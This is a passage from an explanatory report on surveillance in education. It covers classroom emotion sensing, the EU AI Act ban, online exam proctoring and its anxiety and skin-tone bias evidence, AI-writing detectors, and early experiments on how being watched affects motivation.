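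The participants were also imagining a system they had never used. People may get used to a camera after a few weeks, or come to dislike it more. The learning score records only what students expected, because the experiment did not test whether they learned anything. All the participants were university students in Australia whose first language was English, so the experiment is weak evidence about schoolchildren or countries with different attitudes to privacy.

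### What worries students most

In the second part of the experiment, the same students compared six ethical concerns in all 15 possible pairs, choosing the one in each pair that worried them more. A concern could be chosen at most 660 times, because each of the 132 students compared it with the other five.

| Concern | What students worried about | Times chosen | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|---|
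| Autonomy | Having no choice about whether and how the technology is used | 515 | 0.39 |
| Privacy | Having no control over the private information it holds | 462 | 0.27 |
| Transparency | Not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions | 269 | 0.09 |
| Learning benefit | The technology not helping students learn effectively | 261 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | The technology not detecting accurately when students need help | 248 | 0.08 |
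| Fairness | The technology not treating students equally and fairly | 240 | 0.08 |

The last column comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning paired choices into a scale. In this model, the probability that someone chooses concern A over concern B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. A student would choose autonomy over privacy about 59 percent of the time (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.27) = 0.59), and autonomy over fairness about 83 percent.

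Autonomy and privacy are clearly ahead. The order of the other four means little, because only 29 choices separate third place from last. Accuracy might have ranked higher with different wording, because the statement in the comparisons was about the system failing to detect accurately when students need help. When students rated a longer list of concerns one by one, they worried less about the system missing a student who needed help than about it misinterpreting their behaviour and emotions. They also worried more about other people, including teachers, learning how they felt than about a data breach.

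Han and colleagues were surprised that fairness ranked last, given how much research has found racial and gender bias in AI. They suggest that students may not know about this research, or may have cared more about avoiding sensing altogether than about whether the system treated them equally. A ranking across all students can also hide a problem that is serious for only a few. In the written comments, 32 participants questioned whether the system could account for disability, cultural differences or different ways of learning.

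### Performing for the camera

Students who can't avoid the camera may try to behave in ways the system will rate well. This was a prominent theme in Han and colleagues' earlier study, which analysed 65 stories by current and recent university students in China and Australia. Each participant finished a story that began with AI observing students in lectures or group work, or with a system that used such data to assess students and predict their results.

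Many characters in the participants' stories pretend in front of the system. One pretends to understand new material and works harder at home to hide his difficulties from the system. Another discovers that he can easily look engaged without thinking about anything, and that his classmates have discovered this too. The participant who wrote this story cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people treat it as a target.

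Other characters manipulate the system to get what they want. A student asks classmates to exaggerate their boredom so that a professor who only reads out slides will realise the lectures are boring. Another misbehaves, hoping that a prediction of failure will get him out of algebra. In a few stories, students exaggerate their confusion so that the system will send them a teacher. This is surprising, given how much participants in the later experiment disliked such visits. Perhaps a visit is less embarrassing for students who have arranged it themselves.

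The chilling effect leaves a school with less information, and students who act attentive for the software also give it false information. A confused student who looks attentive may get less help than before, because the teacher trusts the dashboard and has stopped watching the students. If developers then train the next version of the software on these performances, it will learn to classify them as attention.

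Students may not do what they imagine in stories, and Han and colleagues treat the stories as possibilities rather than predictions. The stories may also exaggerate resistance, because a revolt is more dramatic than a student forgetting about the camera. But some participants in the later experiment expected to behave in similar ways. One expected to have to act attentive and to find this more distracting than helpful, and another threatened to come to class in a mask and sunglasses. This agreement is only modest evidence that students would react this way, because the same research group ran both studies and both relied on imagined classrooms.

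### Evidence from real classrooms

The best-known real-world trials took place in China. After the school in Hangzhou installed its cameras, a pupil told reporters that it felt as if mysterious eyes were watching the class and that daydreaming no longer seemed safe. In 2019, press reports described a primary school elsewhere in Zhejiang province where children wore headbands that measured their brains' electrical activity. The headbands sent attention scores to the teacher, and lights on the front showed how well each child was supposedly concentrating. The authorities stopped the trial after public criticism.

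The press coverage contained anecdotes about better concentration, but these can't show whether the children learned more. A pupil who is afraid to daydream may be following the lesson or just sitting up straight. The same problem affects trials that use the system's own output as evidence of success. *Integration of AI in STEM Education* (Lodhi and Lodhi, 2025), a review of other research, notes that some monitoring projects report better engagement scores. If the software calculates engagement from posture and gaze, students can raise the score by looking attentive.

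The academic literature is large but mostly technical. The Technical University of Munich's *Artificial intelligence in classroom management* (2026) summarises a systematic review of 104 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Most of the systems analysed students' behaviour, attendance or engagement. Only 29 percent of the studies reported a system that worked in real time, which a teacher would need to help during the lesson. 22 percent discussed ethics or data security, and 13 percent described any measure to protect privacy. The reviewers call for more research on whether such systems work, whether people accept them and how they affect learning.

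There is better evidence for telling teachers which students need help than for using cameras to identify them. Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses, shows teachers who is stuck by displaying symbols above students' heads. According to CQUniversity's *AI wearables are entering classrooms*, students learned more in trials of the glasses, although teachers sometimes disagreed with the alerts and found them hard to fit into a lesson. Lumilo relies on data about how students work through problems in tutoring software, not on their faces. The trials therefore support giving students timely help, but suggest that schools may not need emotion detection to do it.

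A fair test of sensing would use it in randomly chosen classes, tell the students about it, and compare their test results and stress with those of other classes over a term. Such a trial would also raise ethical problems. Han and colleagues studied fiction partly because they did not want to expose students to a technology that might harm them.

### The European ban

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The ban covers nurseries, schools, universities and vocational training, both online and in person.

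According to the European Commission's guidelines, which are not legally binding, software may register that a student is smiling but may not infer that the student is happy. A school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest or attention, or to assess applicants for admission. It also may not require students to use a language app that reads their emotions, although a student may use the same app privately. Drama students may practise with emotion recognition as long as the results can't affect their marks.

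The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, which the guidelines define broadly enough to include faces, voices, posture, heartbeat, brain activity and typing rhythm. It does not cover written text. The ban therefore stops a European school from using a camera to infer from a pupil's face that she is depressed, but not from scanning her essays for signs of depression, as American activity monitoring products do. Other laws, including the EU's data protection rules, still apply to both practices.

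The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. The medical exception can cover a tool that helps autistic students, but not software that checks a class's wellbeing, motivation or stress. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft or fraud does not count. Even when an exception applies, a school must show that it has a specific need and that nothing less intrusive would work, and must limit how long it uses the system and on whom.

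Gaze tracking is harder to classify. The guidelines allow a university to track eye movements in an online exam if the software infers no emotions, but their ban on inferring interest and attention seems to cover many classroom systems that use the same measurements. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* (2026) identifies other unclear cases, such as software that detects moods and software that infers emotions only as a secondary function. The Dutch data protection authority thinks the ban also covers inferring intentions, such as a plan to drop out, but this is unclear.

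Lawyers also disagree about the reason for the ban. The Act refers to the weak science behind emotion recognition, and some commentators worry that this justification will disappear if the technology improves. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, replies that the main justification is schools' power over students. Even a perfectly accurate system would let an institution act on a student's feelings, and the student could hardly refuse. The Australian students' ranking fits his argument, since they cared far more about having a choice than about accuracy. But power alone can't fully explain the ban, because schools also have power over students whose essays they scan, and the ban doesn't cover essay scanning.

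Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the Commission announced wider enforcement of the Act, including its prohibited practices, from 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office, national authorities and the European Data Protection Supervisor share responsibility for enforcement. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

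Systems that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. Digital Watch's *AI education guidelines updated by European Commission* lists behaviour monitoring in schools as a possible example. But the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027. Until then, a classroom gaze tracker that infers no emotions may be subject to neither the ban nor those duties.

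## Do exam proctoring and AI-writing checks harm honest students?

Online proctoring makes some honest students more anxious and may lower the marks of the most anxious. One widely used product has flagged students with dark skin about five times as often as students with light skin. The overall harm is hard to measure because proctoring also prevents some cheating, and both less cheating and more anxiety lower scores. AI-text detectors, which estimate whether AI wrote a text, can harm honest students by leaving them to disprove an accusation based on a percentage.

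### From a webcam image to a suspicion score

*Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams* (Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) divides online proctoring into live, recorded and automated types. In live proctoring, a person watches the student by webcam during the exam. In recorded proctoring, someone reviews the video and computer logs afterwards. In automated proctoring, software flags suspicious moments for a person to check.

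The court record in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State University* (US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio, 2022) describes the university's proctored exams. Before the exam, students hold an identity card next to their face and then turn the camera around the room. One program stops them from opening other software or websites, and another records them until they finish.

Automated proctoring software searches the video for a face. If it finds none for long enough, it adds a "missing from frame" flag to the exam's timeline. A second face or the sound of talking triggers other flags. Some products also estimate where the student is looking and log mouse movements, window changes, and copying and pasting. Students can be flagged without doing anything suspicious. Respondus Monitor, which Cleveland State uses, also flags lost internet connections, and a face detector can fail when a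 student rests their chin on their hand.

The software then combines the flags into a score. Respondus Monitor gives each student a low, medium or high "priority" and lists the high-priority students first for the instructor. Proctorio produces two scores, which Woldeab and Brothen (2021) describe in *Video Surveillance of Online Exam Proctoring*. The abnormalities score counts how often a student did something differently from the average test-taker. The suspicion score draws on the number of video frames the software classified as suspicious.

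Comparing students with the average is a problem for anyone who works in an unusual way. A student who magnifies the text and scrolls constantly may look abnormal while following every rule. A low score doesn't prove honesty either. *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* describes a controlled test with 30 computer science students, in which the software flagged none of the six the researchers had asked to cheat. Proctoring may still deter cheating that it can't detect, if students believe it works.

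### Does proctoring make students more anxious?

Test anxiety is worry and physical tension before or during an exam. Some people have it as a lasting trait, in every exam, while others feel it only on a particular day. To show that proctoring causes harm, researchers must separate the anxiety it adds from the anxiety students already have.

The largest study of the question is *The fear of big brother* (2022), by Conijn and colleagues, who surveyed 1,760 students in 105 courses at one faculty of a Dutch university, in four rounds over a year of the pandemic. Students reported more test anxiety when an exam was proctored, but they performed no worse and found the exam no harder. They also reported being no less tempted to cheat, though proctoring may still deter some students who are tempted. Because the researchers did not assign proctoring at random, courses with and without it may have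 differed in other ways.

Woldeab and Brothen's 2021 study is often cited in defence of proctoring. They surveyed 237 American undergraduates who took their exams through Proctorio. Most agreed that proctored exams were more stressful. The more anxious students scored slightly lower on the final exam, but this link almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for general test anxiety. Worry about being wrongly flagged was unrelated to scores. They concluded that neither kind of worry directly lowered performance.

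This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. Everyone in the study was proctored, so there was no unproctored group to compare them with. One of the main analyses also controlled for students' scores on three earlier exams, also taken through Proctorio. If anxiety about the camera lowered a student's marks every time, those earlier scores would already include the loss, and the analysis would miss it. The study also understates how common complaints were. In the course evaluation, 22 students mentioned anxiety, worry or discomfort. The paper reports this as 6.6 percent of the class, but only 155 students completed the evaluation, so it is 14 percent of those who answered.

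Proctorio's *Proctoring Decisions Can’t Be Made in a Vacuum* uses this study and an older one to argue that webcams do not measurably raise most students' anxiety. The older study, Kolski and Weible's *Examining the Relationship Between Student Test Anxiety and Webcam Based Exam Proctoring* (2018), compared students' behaviour on webcam with their own reports of test anxiety. According to Proctorio, the study covered 3,983 exams and found that students with high test anxiety showed signs of stress, but found no evidence that the webcam caused their stress.

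That defence is weak because recordings of students on webcam can't show how the same students would have felt without one. Kolski and Weible call their research exploratory. They also found that the most common behaviours, such as a change in the direction of gaze, did not match the physical symptoms usually reported for test anxiety, so video may be a bad way to measure anxiety. Their result is also a problem for the industry because some products flag looking away from the screen, which is normal in an exam.

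Kwapisz and colleagues interviewed 16 American students with official disability accommodations, whose accounts suggest how proctoring could make anxiety worse. A student who fears that the software will misread a movement starts to watch their own body. This distracts them from the questions, which makes them more anxious and more likely to fidget. Most of the 16 felt anxious or stressed about exams in general, so their accounts help explain how proctoring affects anxious students but don't show how many students are affected.

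Practice may help. Proctorio cites research by Ruzgar and Chua-Chow in which a practice test and clear instructions reduced anxiety about online testing, and Woldeab and Brothen recommend several proctored exams that count for little before one that counts for a lot. This takes little effort, so universities that use proctoring have little reason not to do it. Pereles and Romero-García (2026), in *The transformational role of perceived self-efficacy*, a systematic review of research on anxiety in online exams, also recommend psychological support and more inclusive exams. But the research is still limited. Woldeab and Brothen (2026), in *Students’ Experiences with Online Proctoring*, call it fragmented, and were still developing a standard questionnaire about students' experiences of proctored exams.

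### Why do scores fall when someone is watching?

In most experiments, students score lower with a proctor. Universities tend to take this as a sign that proctoring works, while critics tend to take it as a sign that it harms students.

A lower average score under proctoring doesn't by itself show whether honest students were harmed. Suppose a class averages 80 percent without proctoring and 72 percent with it. If a fifth of the students had been cheating and gaining 40 points each, stopping them would lower the average by 8 points without changing honest students' scores. The average would also fall by 8 points if nobody had cheated but proctoring made two-fifths of the students so nervous that they lost 20 points each.

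The two explanations do make different predictions about other things that researchers can measure:

| What to measure | If proctoring reduces cheating | If proctoring increases anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Questions whose answers are hard to look up | The gap shrinks | The gap stays |
| Students' earlier grades | They predict proctored scores better | They may predict proctored scores worse |
| Webcam compared with a supervised exam room | Similar scores | Lower scores on webcam, if the webcam is the problem |
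| Who loses most | Students who gain most from cheating | Students with high test anxiety |

Harmon and Lambrinos tested the prediction about earlier grades in 2008. They reasoned that scores on an honest exam should largely follow ability, and that cheating weakens this link by letting weak students score well. Earlier grades explained more of the variation in scores on their proctored exam than on their unproctored one, which suggested cheating on the unproctored exam. However, if students with low grades are also the most anxious, proctoring could lower their scores and produce the same pattern even if nobody cheated.

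Steger, Schroeders and Gnambs (2020), in *A Meta-Analysis of Test Scores in Proctored and Unproctored Ability Assessments*, used predictions like these to decide what to compare across studies, including how much was at stake and how easy it was to cheat. Researchers can also look for cheating in unproctored exams. Klijn, Mdaghri Alaoui and Vorsatz (2022), in *Academic integrity in on-line exams*, studied one at a Spanish university, where almost 500 students got the questions in different orders and could not go back. If students pass on answers, those who reach a question later should do better on it. The exam had no camera, so fear of one could not explain that pattern.

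### What the trials found

The most detailed randomised trial is *Do Human Proctors and Anxiety Affect Exam Scores in Open-book Online Exams?* (Sarmiento Barbieri, Chiang and Vázquez, 2024). Its 567 participants were taking an economics course with three midterm exams at a public university in Illinois. Each student was randomly assigned one midterm to take on a laptop in a classroom with a human proctor, and took the other two unsupervised. For each midterm, all students sat the same exam at the same time. They were allowed to use notes and textbooks but not to consult anyone else.

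Scores were 7.8 points lower with a proctor. Each student took exams under both conditions, so the gap can't come from weaker students being proctored more often. The gap was about 5 points on the first exam, 8 on the second and 10 on the third, judging from each group's average scores. The paper's text gives 16 points for the second exam, which seems to be a misreading of its regression table.

Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues measured test anxiety with a ten-item questionnaire and found that more anxious students lost more points. Scores fell by about 4 points for students with low anxiety, 7 for those with moderate anxiety and 11 for those with high anxiety. The researchers conclude that anxiety explains part of the gap, but the extra loss among highly anxious students was only marginally significant. It could also arise because students who have not understood the course have good reason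 to be anxious and the most to gain from a friend's answers. Students with the lowest grades lost about 12 points, compared with 4 for those with the highest, which fits either explanation.

Students in the trial were also more likely to miss an exam if it was proctored. Of the 192 students due to take the third exam with a proctor, 41 missed it, compared with none of the other 375. On the second exam, 25 of the 194 students in the proctored group were absent, compared with two of the other 373. The paper does not explain these absences. Some students may have stayed away because supervision frightened them, and others because they had been relying on help. Either way, the students who turned up are not a fair sample, and if the absent ones would have done badly, the true drop is larger than 7.8 points.

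In two earlier field experiments, reported in *Can we stay one step ahead of cheaters?*, the same three researchers found that scores were 11 percent lower with proctoring. The drop was larger with a human proctor than with a remote tool that monitored students at home by webcam. The human proctor probably lowered scores just by making cheating harder. If the camera were the main cause of the drop, the remote tool should have had the larger effect.

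*Academic dishonesty and monitoring in online exams* (Alguacil, Herranz-Zarzoso and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised trial in an introductory microeconomics course. The researchers watched some students by webcam over Google Meet during a closed-book final and left others unobserved. The observed students scored significantly lower, and the researchers judged that cheating among the unobserved students explained the difference better than anxiety among the observed ones. They used an ordinary video call with no automated flags, so the trial provides little evidence about fear of proctoring software.

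Not every experiment has found a gap in scores between proctored and unproctored students. In *Utilizing webcam-based proctoring to deter misconduct in online exams*, two groups took the same exams with the same instructor, one with a webcam proctor and one without. Their scores did not differ significantly, but the proctored group finished much faster. Looking up answers takes time, so this is some evidence of cheating in the unproctored group, although the proctored students might also have hurried because the camera made them nervous.

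The newest evidence favours the anxiety explanation. *Watching you watching me* (McClure Brenchley, Merges and Sabourin, 2026) compared sections of three online psychology courses at St. John Fisher University, with 112 students in total. Some sections had online proctoring for the first exam and others had none. Proctored students scored lower whether or not the exam was open-book, and a statistical analysis attributed part of the drop to test anxiety. The open-book result matters because students were allowed to look things up, which left less cheating for a proctor to prevent, although they could still have helped each other. The study is also small and has been presented only as a conference poster. Its analysis can show that anxiety and low scores went together as the theory predicts, but an unprepared student could be anxious because they expect a low score.

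Comparing two supervised groups avoids much of this difficulty, because neither group can easily cheat. Woldeab and Brothen (2019), in *21st Century Assessment*, studied 631 psychology students. For the final exam, 587 sat in a supervised testing centre and 44 worked at home while staff watched by webcam. The two groups' averages were almost identical, at 156 and 155 out of 200. In the webcam group, students with high test anxiety averaged 145 and the rest averaged 162. Anxiety was more closely linked to low scores in that group than in the testing centre, but the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

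These results suggest that webcams do little harm on average but more harm to anxious students. The evidence is weak because it depends on 44 people who chose to be on webcam. Students who hated the idea could go to the testing centre, so the study may underestimate the harm to students who have no choice.

Reduced cheating probably accounts for most of the fall in scores in these trials. Researchers found gaps as large as 8 or 10 points between supervised and unsupervised exams, but Woldeab and Brothen found none between two kinds of supervision. The Dutch students became more anxious but did no worse. However, an average can hide a real loss for the minority with high test anxiety, and none of these trials tested whether automated flags frighten people more than a human observer does.

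A better experiment would put every student in a supervised exam room and randomly assign half to also have proctoring software running on their laptops. Nobody could easily cheat, so the software's effect on anxiety would be the most likely cause of any difference in scores. If the software lowered scores by 2 points in the exam room and by 8 points at home, reduced cheating would explain roughly 6 of the 8.

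### Whom does the software misread?

Proctoring software flags students whose faces it can't detect, regardless of how they behave. *Racial, skin tone, and sex disparities in automated proctoring software* (2022) examined Respondus Monitor reports on 357 students in four large science courses at the University of Louisville in autumn 2020. The researchers classified each student's skin tone from the photograph taken at the start of the exam.

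| | Darker skin | Medium skin | Lighter skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 41 | 187 | 129 |
| Average flags per exam | 6.07 | 1.91 | 1.19 |
| "Missing from frame" flags | 4.79 | 1.39 | 0.83 |
| Share of the exam with a face detected | 78% | 87% | 92% |
| Share of the exam under a flag | 7.6% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Students with darker skin were also more likely to receive a medium or high priority score, and the disparity was greatest for women with the darkest skin. The researchers watched the 298 videos still available to see whether behaviour could explain the difference. They found no significant differences in cheating, noise or leaving the frame. Students with darker skin were more often lit from behind or the side, which makes a face harder to detect, but this difference was too small to account for the flags.

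The scores were also poor at identifying cheating. In the same videos, the researchers saw possible cheating by 12 students, eight of whom the software had given a low priority. About 18 percent of all students had a medium or high priority. If that was also true of the 298, the software flagged around 54 of them, and the researchers suspected only four of those of cheating. More than nine in ten of its warnings would then have been false alarms, though the true figure may be lower because some cheating will have happened off camera.

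Woldeab and Brothen found no such bias in Proctorio. Non-white students had slightly higher suspicion and abnormality scores than white students, but the differences were not significant. Both results may be right, since the products are different. Woldeab and Brothen also grouped all non-white students together, which could hide a problem that mainly affects those with the darkest skin. The Louisville figures are for a 2020 version of Respondus's product, which the company may have improved since. A university that uses such software today would need to run the same test on the current version.

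The usual advice to students with dark skin is to add more light. The Christian Science Monitor's *Online exams raise concerns of racial bias in facial recognition* describes how an exam program locked Areeb Khan, a law student, out of a practice bar exam because of "poor lighting". He tried again in the bathroom, the brightest room in his New York flat, without success. Even when the advice works, some students have to sit an exam with a lamp in their face, and are reminded beforehand that the software has trouble with people like them.

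Proctoring software can also flag disabled students for how they move. Kwapisz and colleagues collect earlier reports of software flagging students who look away often or make repetitive movements to calm themselves, as some autistic people do. One student was thrown out of a test for using a zoom function. These individual cases do not show how often this happens, but a program that treats unusual movement as suspicious will flag people whose disability makes them move unusually.

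Human review is supposed to catch these errors, but it takes time. At Tilburg University in the Netherlands, proctoring produced so many reports that the economics school's examination board declared a general pardon for students still waiting for results, according to the university's newspaper, Univers. Some students had waited a month to learn that they had been reported, and staff often advised them to register for the resit just in case. An honest student could therefore spend weeks revising for an exam they had already passed.

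### Room scans and the law

Proctoring also intrudes on students it never flags. Erasmus Magazine's *You're guilty until proven innocent* reports that students in Rotterdam had to film their rooms and show their ears to the webcam, and that a Muslim student hated having to do so.

An American court has ruled one such practice, the room scan, unconstitutional. Aaron Ogletree was studying chemistry at Cleveland State, a public university, and had a remote exam in February 2021. Two hours before it, the testing service emailed him to say that a proctor would check his surroundings. He replied that he had confidential tax documents out in his workspace and no time to put them away. His bedroom was the only suitable place for the exam in the home he shared with his mother and two siblings. The proctor asked him to scan the room, and he did so for less than a minute. Other students taking the test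 could see such scans, and the university's contractor kept the recording.

Ogletree sued under the Fourth Amendment, which protects Americans from unreasonable searches by the government. The university replied that room scans were routine, brief and not coerced. It relied on *Wyman v. James*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision that a caseworker's visit to a welfare recipient's home was not a search. The US District Court for the Northern District of Ohio rejected these arguments and ruled for Ogletree. It reasoned that a routine practice can still violate a reasonable expectation of privacy, and that a room scan reveals the inside of a home, which the public could not otherwise see.

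The ruling is narrow. Cassulo (2023), in *Ogletree v. Cleveland State Univ*, explains that the injunction protects only Ogletree, whose room the university may not scan without his express consent or a reasonable alternative. The university had appealed when Cassulo was writing. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Federal Court deems university’s use of room scans within the home unconstitutional* notes that the decision depended partly on Cleveland State being a public institution, so it does little for students at private universities. The case also concerned a room scan requested by a human proctor, and the court did not decide whether software may record and score a student throughout an exam.

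The European Union's AI Act classifies AI that monitors students for prohibited behaviour during tests as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) interpret this as covering every level of education, from early childhood to adult courses. Universities may keep using high-risk products, subject to requirements on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. A European test of accuracy across skin tones would be particularly useful after the Louisville results.

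The AI Omnibus, a law amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules, including these duties. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that it entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules for exam monitoring now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

### How AI-text detectors accuse honest writers

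Webcams can't monitor an essay that a student writes over several weeks, and lecturers can't reliably recognise AI writing themselves. *Evaluation in the Age of AI* (Chowdhury and Khan, 2026) cites research by Deans and colleagues in which ChatGPT's graduate coursework earned passing marks or better, and subject experts were only slightly better than chance at recognising it. Many universities therefore run students' work through an AI-text detector.

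An AI-writing detector usually works like the software that scans students' messages, scoring text and flagging it if the score passes a threshold, but it is trained on examples of human and AI writing. Some detectors also measure how predictable the text is. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, so its prose tends to be predictable, and these detectors give predictable text a higher AI score.

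This method can mistake predictable human writing for AI writing. Students working in a second language often use common words and simple constructions. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford tested seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English-language proficiency test. On average, the detectors classified 61 percent of these essays as AI-written, but they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the proficiency essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, so an honest student could reduce the risk of being flagged by using AI.

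Those detectors are now old, so their error rates should not be applied to current products. Any error rate goes out of date quickly, because it depends on which AI model wrote the text, how much the student edited it, how long the text is, and what score the detector requires before flagging it. A university needs to know how a detector performs on its own students' writing.

Even a low rate of false alarms affects many people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and a detector catches 80 of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the honest essays. Nine honest students are then flagged, about one in ten of all those flagged. If the detector wrongly flags 5 percent, that rises to 45 honest students, more than a third of all those flagged. The risk also adds up over a degree. A student who submits 40 honest essays, each with an independent 1 percent chance of a false alarm, has a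 33 percent chance of at least one. In practice the errors won't be independent. Most students may never have a false alarm, while a few with a plain or formulaic style have several, and a lecturer may take the repeated flags as confirmation of cheating.

A lecturer who doubts a proctoring flag can watch the video and see, for example, that the student was only stretching. An AI-writing detector scores only the text, so the same essay would get the same score whether or not the student had cheated. To check the score, the lecturer needs other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student about the essay.

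University staff seem to know this. Chowdhury and Khan surveyed 20 people in higher education in North America and Bangladesh in autumn 2025. Fifteen said their institution relied heavily on detection software, but only four were highly confident that it was accurate and fair. Some described themselves as prosecutors who spent hours gathering circumstantial evidence. A sample of 20 is weak evidence of how common these views are, so the survey is useful mainly as an example of how an institution can keep using a tool that its own staff don't trust.

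Chowdhury and Khan also describe a "disclosure trap", in which students hide even permitted uses of AI because they expect a lower mark if they admit to them. Detectors could make this worse. A student who used AI only for a permitted grammar check may feel safer saying nothing if they think the software can't distinguish this from cheating.

The legal position of AI-writing detectors in Europe is unclear. The high-risk category for exam monitoring refers to behaviour "during tests", which does not obviously include checking a submitted essay.

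### Writing under a recorder

Some students and universities now rely on records of how a text was written. Ordinary word processors can save earlier versions, and specialised tools log each keystroke, pause, deletion and paste, so a lecturer can replay the essay as the student wrote it. A record of an essay growing over six evenings, with false starts and rewritten paragraphs, is much better evidence of honest work than an AI detector's percentage score.

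A log can also be misleading. A cheat can retype AI text, and an honest student who drafts on paper or in another program will seem to have pasted in whole paragraphs. Dictation software, which some disabled students depend on, can produce a similar pattern. Lecturers also have to decide how much pausing and revising is normal, so they may again penalise people who work in an unusual way.

The students most worried about false accusations take extra steps to protect themselves. In 2025 The New York Times reported on a student at the University of Houston-Downtown who overturned an accusation with time-stamped evidence of her drafts, and then recorded her screen while she wrote later assignments. One case can't show how common this is, but it shows that the burden of proof can lead a student to monitor herself as protection against the university's software.

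Logging also records every sentence a student wrote and then deleted, which teachers have not traditionally seen. There is evidence that people hold back when they know someone is collecting their data, so some students may stop trying out risky ideas in their drafts. This effect may not be widespread, since students are already guarded when they write for a mark. A sensible precaution would be to let students keep their own logs and show them only if someone questions their work.

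### The case for checking, and exams that need less of it

Universities also have a duty to honest students. If a course gives top marks to the best tenth of the class, each cheater in that tenth displaces a student who did the work. Employers who learn that a degree is easy to get by cheating will also trust every graduate's degree less. Marano and colleagues note that students say they are more likely to cheat without a proctor, partly because it is easier and partly because they take the lack of a proctor as a sign that the university doesn't value the exam.

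Many students accept the argument. In another survey by Woldeab and Brothen, students thought proctoring reduced cheating and made their results more credible to employers and graduate schools, and they preferred it to exams in a classroom. Proctorio cites a study by McEdwards and Underhill in which 64 percent of 245 online students made AI proctoring their first choice and only 4 percent chose an in-person exam. These students had already decided to study online, often because of jobs, children or disabilities, so they are not typical of all students. Without online proctoring, though, they may have to travel a long way to take an exam or be unable to take it.

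This is a good argument for offering online proctoring, but a weaker one for requiring it, and it does not justify every feature. A university could supervise by ordinary video call, as in the Spanish trial, without scoring eye movements. It could also drop the room scan, or wait to act on a flag until a person has watched the recording.

Changing the exam can reduce the need for monitoring. Sarmiento Barbieri and colleagues summarise several methods, including random question order and tighter time limits. They also cite Hill and LoPalo, who found that students did better in online exams when the questions came from publishers' collections, which are easy to find on the web, than when lecturers wrote new ones. Writing new questions takes only the lecturer's time and doesn't intrude on anyone. However, none of these methods stops a student from paying someone else to sit the exam, and tight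 time limits also cause stress.

For essays, Chowdhury and Khan recommend assessing how students reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Students might solve problems in class with limited resources, annotate their drafts or defend their work in a conversation. Chowdhury and Khan also cite research by Kofinas and colleagues showing that language models handle realistic tasks well, such as advising an imaginary client. Some lecturers had hoped such tasks would stop students from relying on AI, even without supervision.

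Only four of the 20 people in Chowdhury and Khan's survey reported a fundamental redesign of assessment, and the time it takes is an obvious reason. A 15-minute oral exam for each of 400 students takes 100 hours. Oral exams would also frighten some of the students who dread a webcam, and an accent or a face can bias an examiner just as it can bias software. Annotated drafts are also a form of monitoring, although the student decides what to show.

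A university can limit the harm to honest students by supervising only the assessments whose results it needs to guarantee. It might hold a few supervised exams in person for the qualifications that employers and the public rely on, with a webcam option for students who can't travel. It could drop cameras and detectors for weekly exercises, where students who cheat mainly harm their own learning.

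## Does being watched weaken motivation, trust and the sense of safety?

Surveillance can make people lose interest in something they enjoy, according to a few small laboratory experiments, most of them decades old. Its effects on trust and the sense of safety are less certain. Some students say surveillance reassures them and others say it makes them anxious, but researchers have rarely followed either group over time.

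Activity monitoring can last for a student's whole time at school, so any slow effect on motivation or trust could reach every monitored student, including those who never set off an alert.

### Why surveillance might spoil an interest

Intrinsic motivation means doing something because it is interesting, rather than to earn a reward or avoid a penalty. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, holds that people stay motivated when they feel they are acting by choice, can do the task well and have good relationships with the people around them. Deci and Ryan (1987) distinguish between conditions that support people's autonomy and conditions that control them. A student will probably feel controlled if she thinks the teacher is watching her screen to catch her slacking, but she may not if the teacher is watching to help with a project she chose.

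A different explanation, from attribution theory, is that people work out their own motives partly from their circumstances. A girl who does puzzles in an empty room will probably conclude that she likes puzzles. If a camera is pointing at her, she can put her effort down to the camera, so she has less reason to continue once it is gone. On this account, any obvious observer could weaken her interest, whereas self-determination theory predicts that the effect depends on why she thinks someone is watching.

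### The camera experiments

Mark Lepper and David Greene ran the best-known experiment in 1975, with 80 nursery school children aged four and five. Each child solved six puzzles in a room with a television camera. Some children learned that an adult would watch them through it from time to time, while for others the camera pointed away. Two weeks later, the researchers discreetly observed the children in their normal classroom, where they could choose what to play with. Those who had been watched played with the puzzles less than the others did. *Effects of Surveillance on Intrinsic Motivation* (Rajala, 1976) reports that it made no difference whether the adult had watched during four of the six puzzles or only one.

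Rajala doubted that such young children understood what the camera was for, and pointed out that other children in the classroom might have been using the puzzles. In his own experiment, he avoided both problems by testing 68 male undergraduates individually. Each spent 20 minutes building models from a construction toy. For a quarter of them, the experimenter sat in the room taking notes, and for another quarter, a camera with a red light pointed at the table. The rest worked alone, half of them with a camera that faced the wall. The experimenter then left each student alone, supposedly to score the models, and used a hidden camera to time how long he went on playing.

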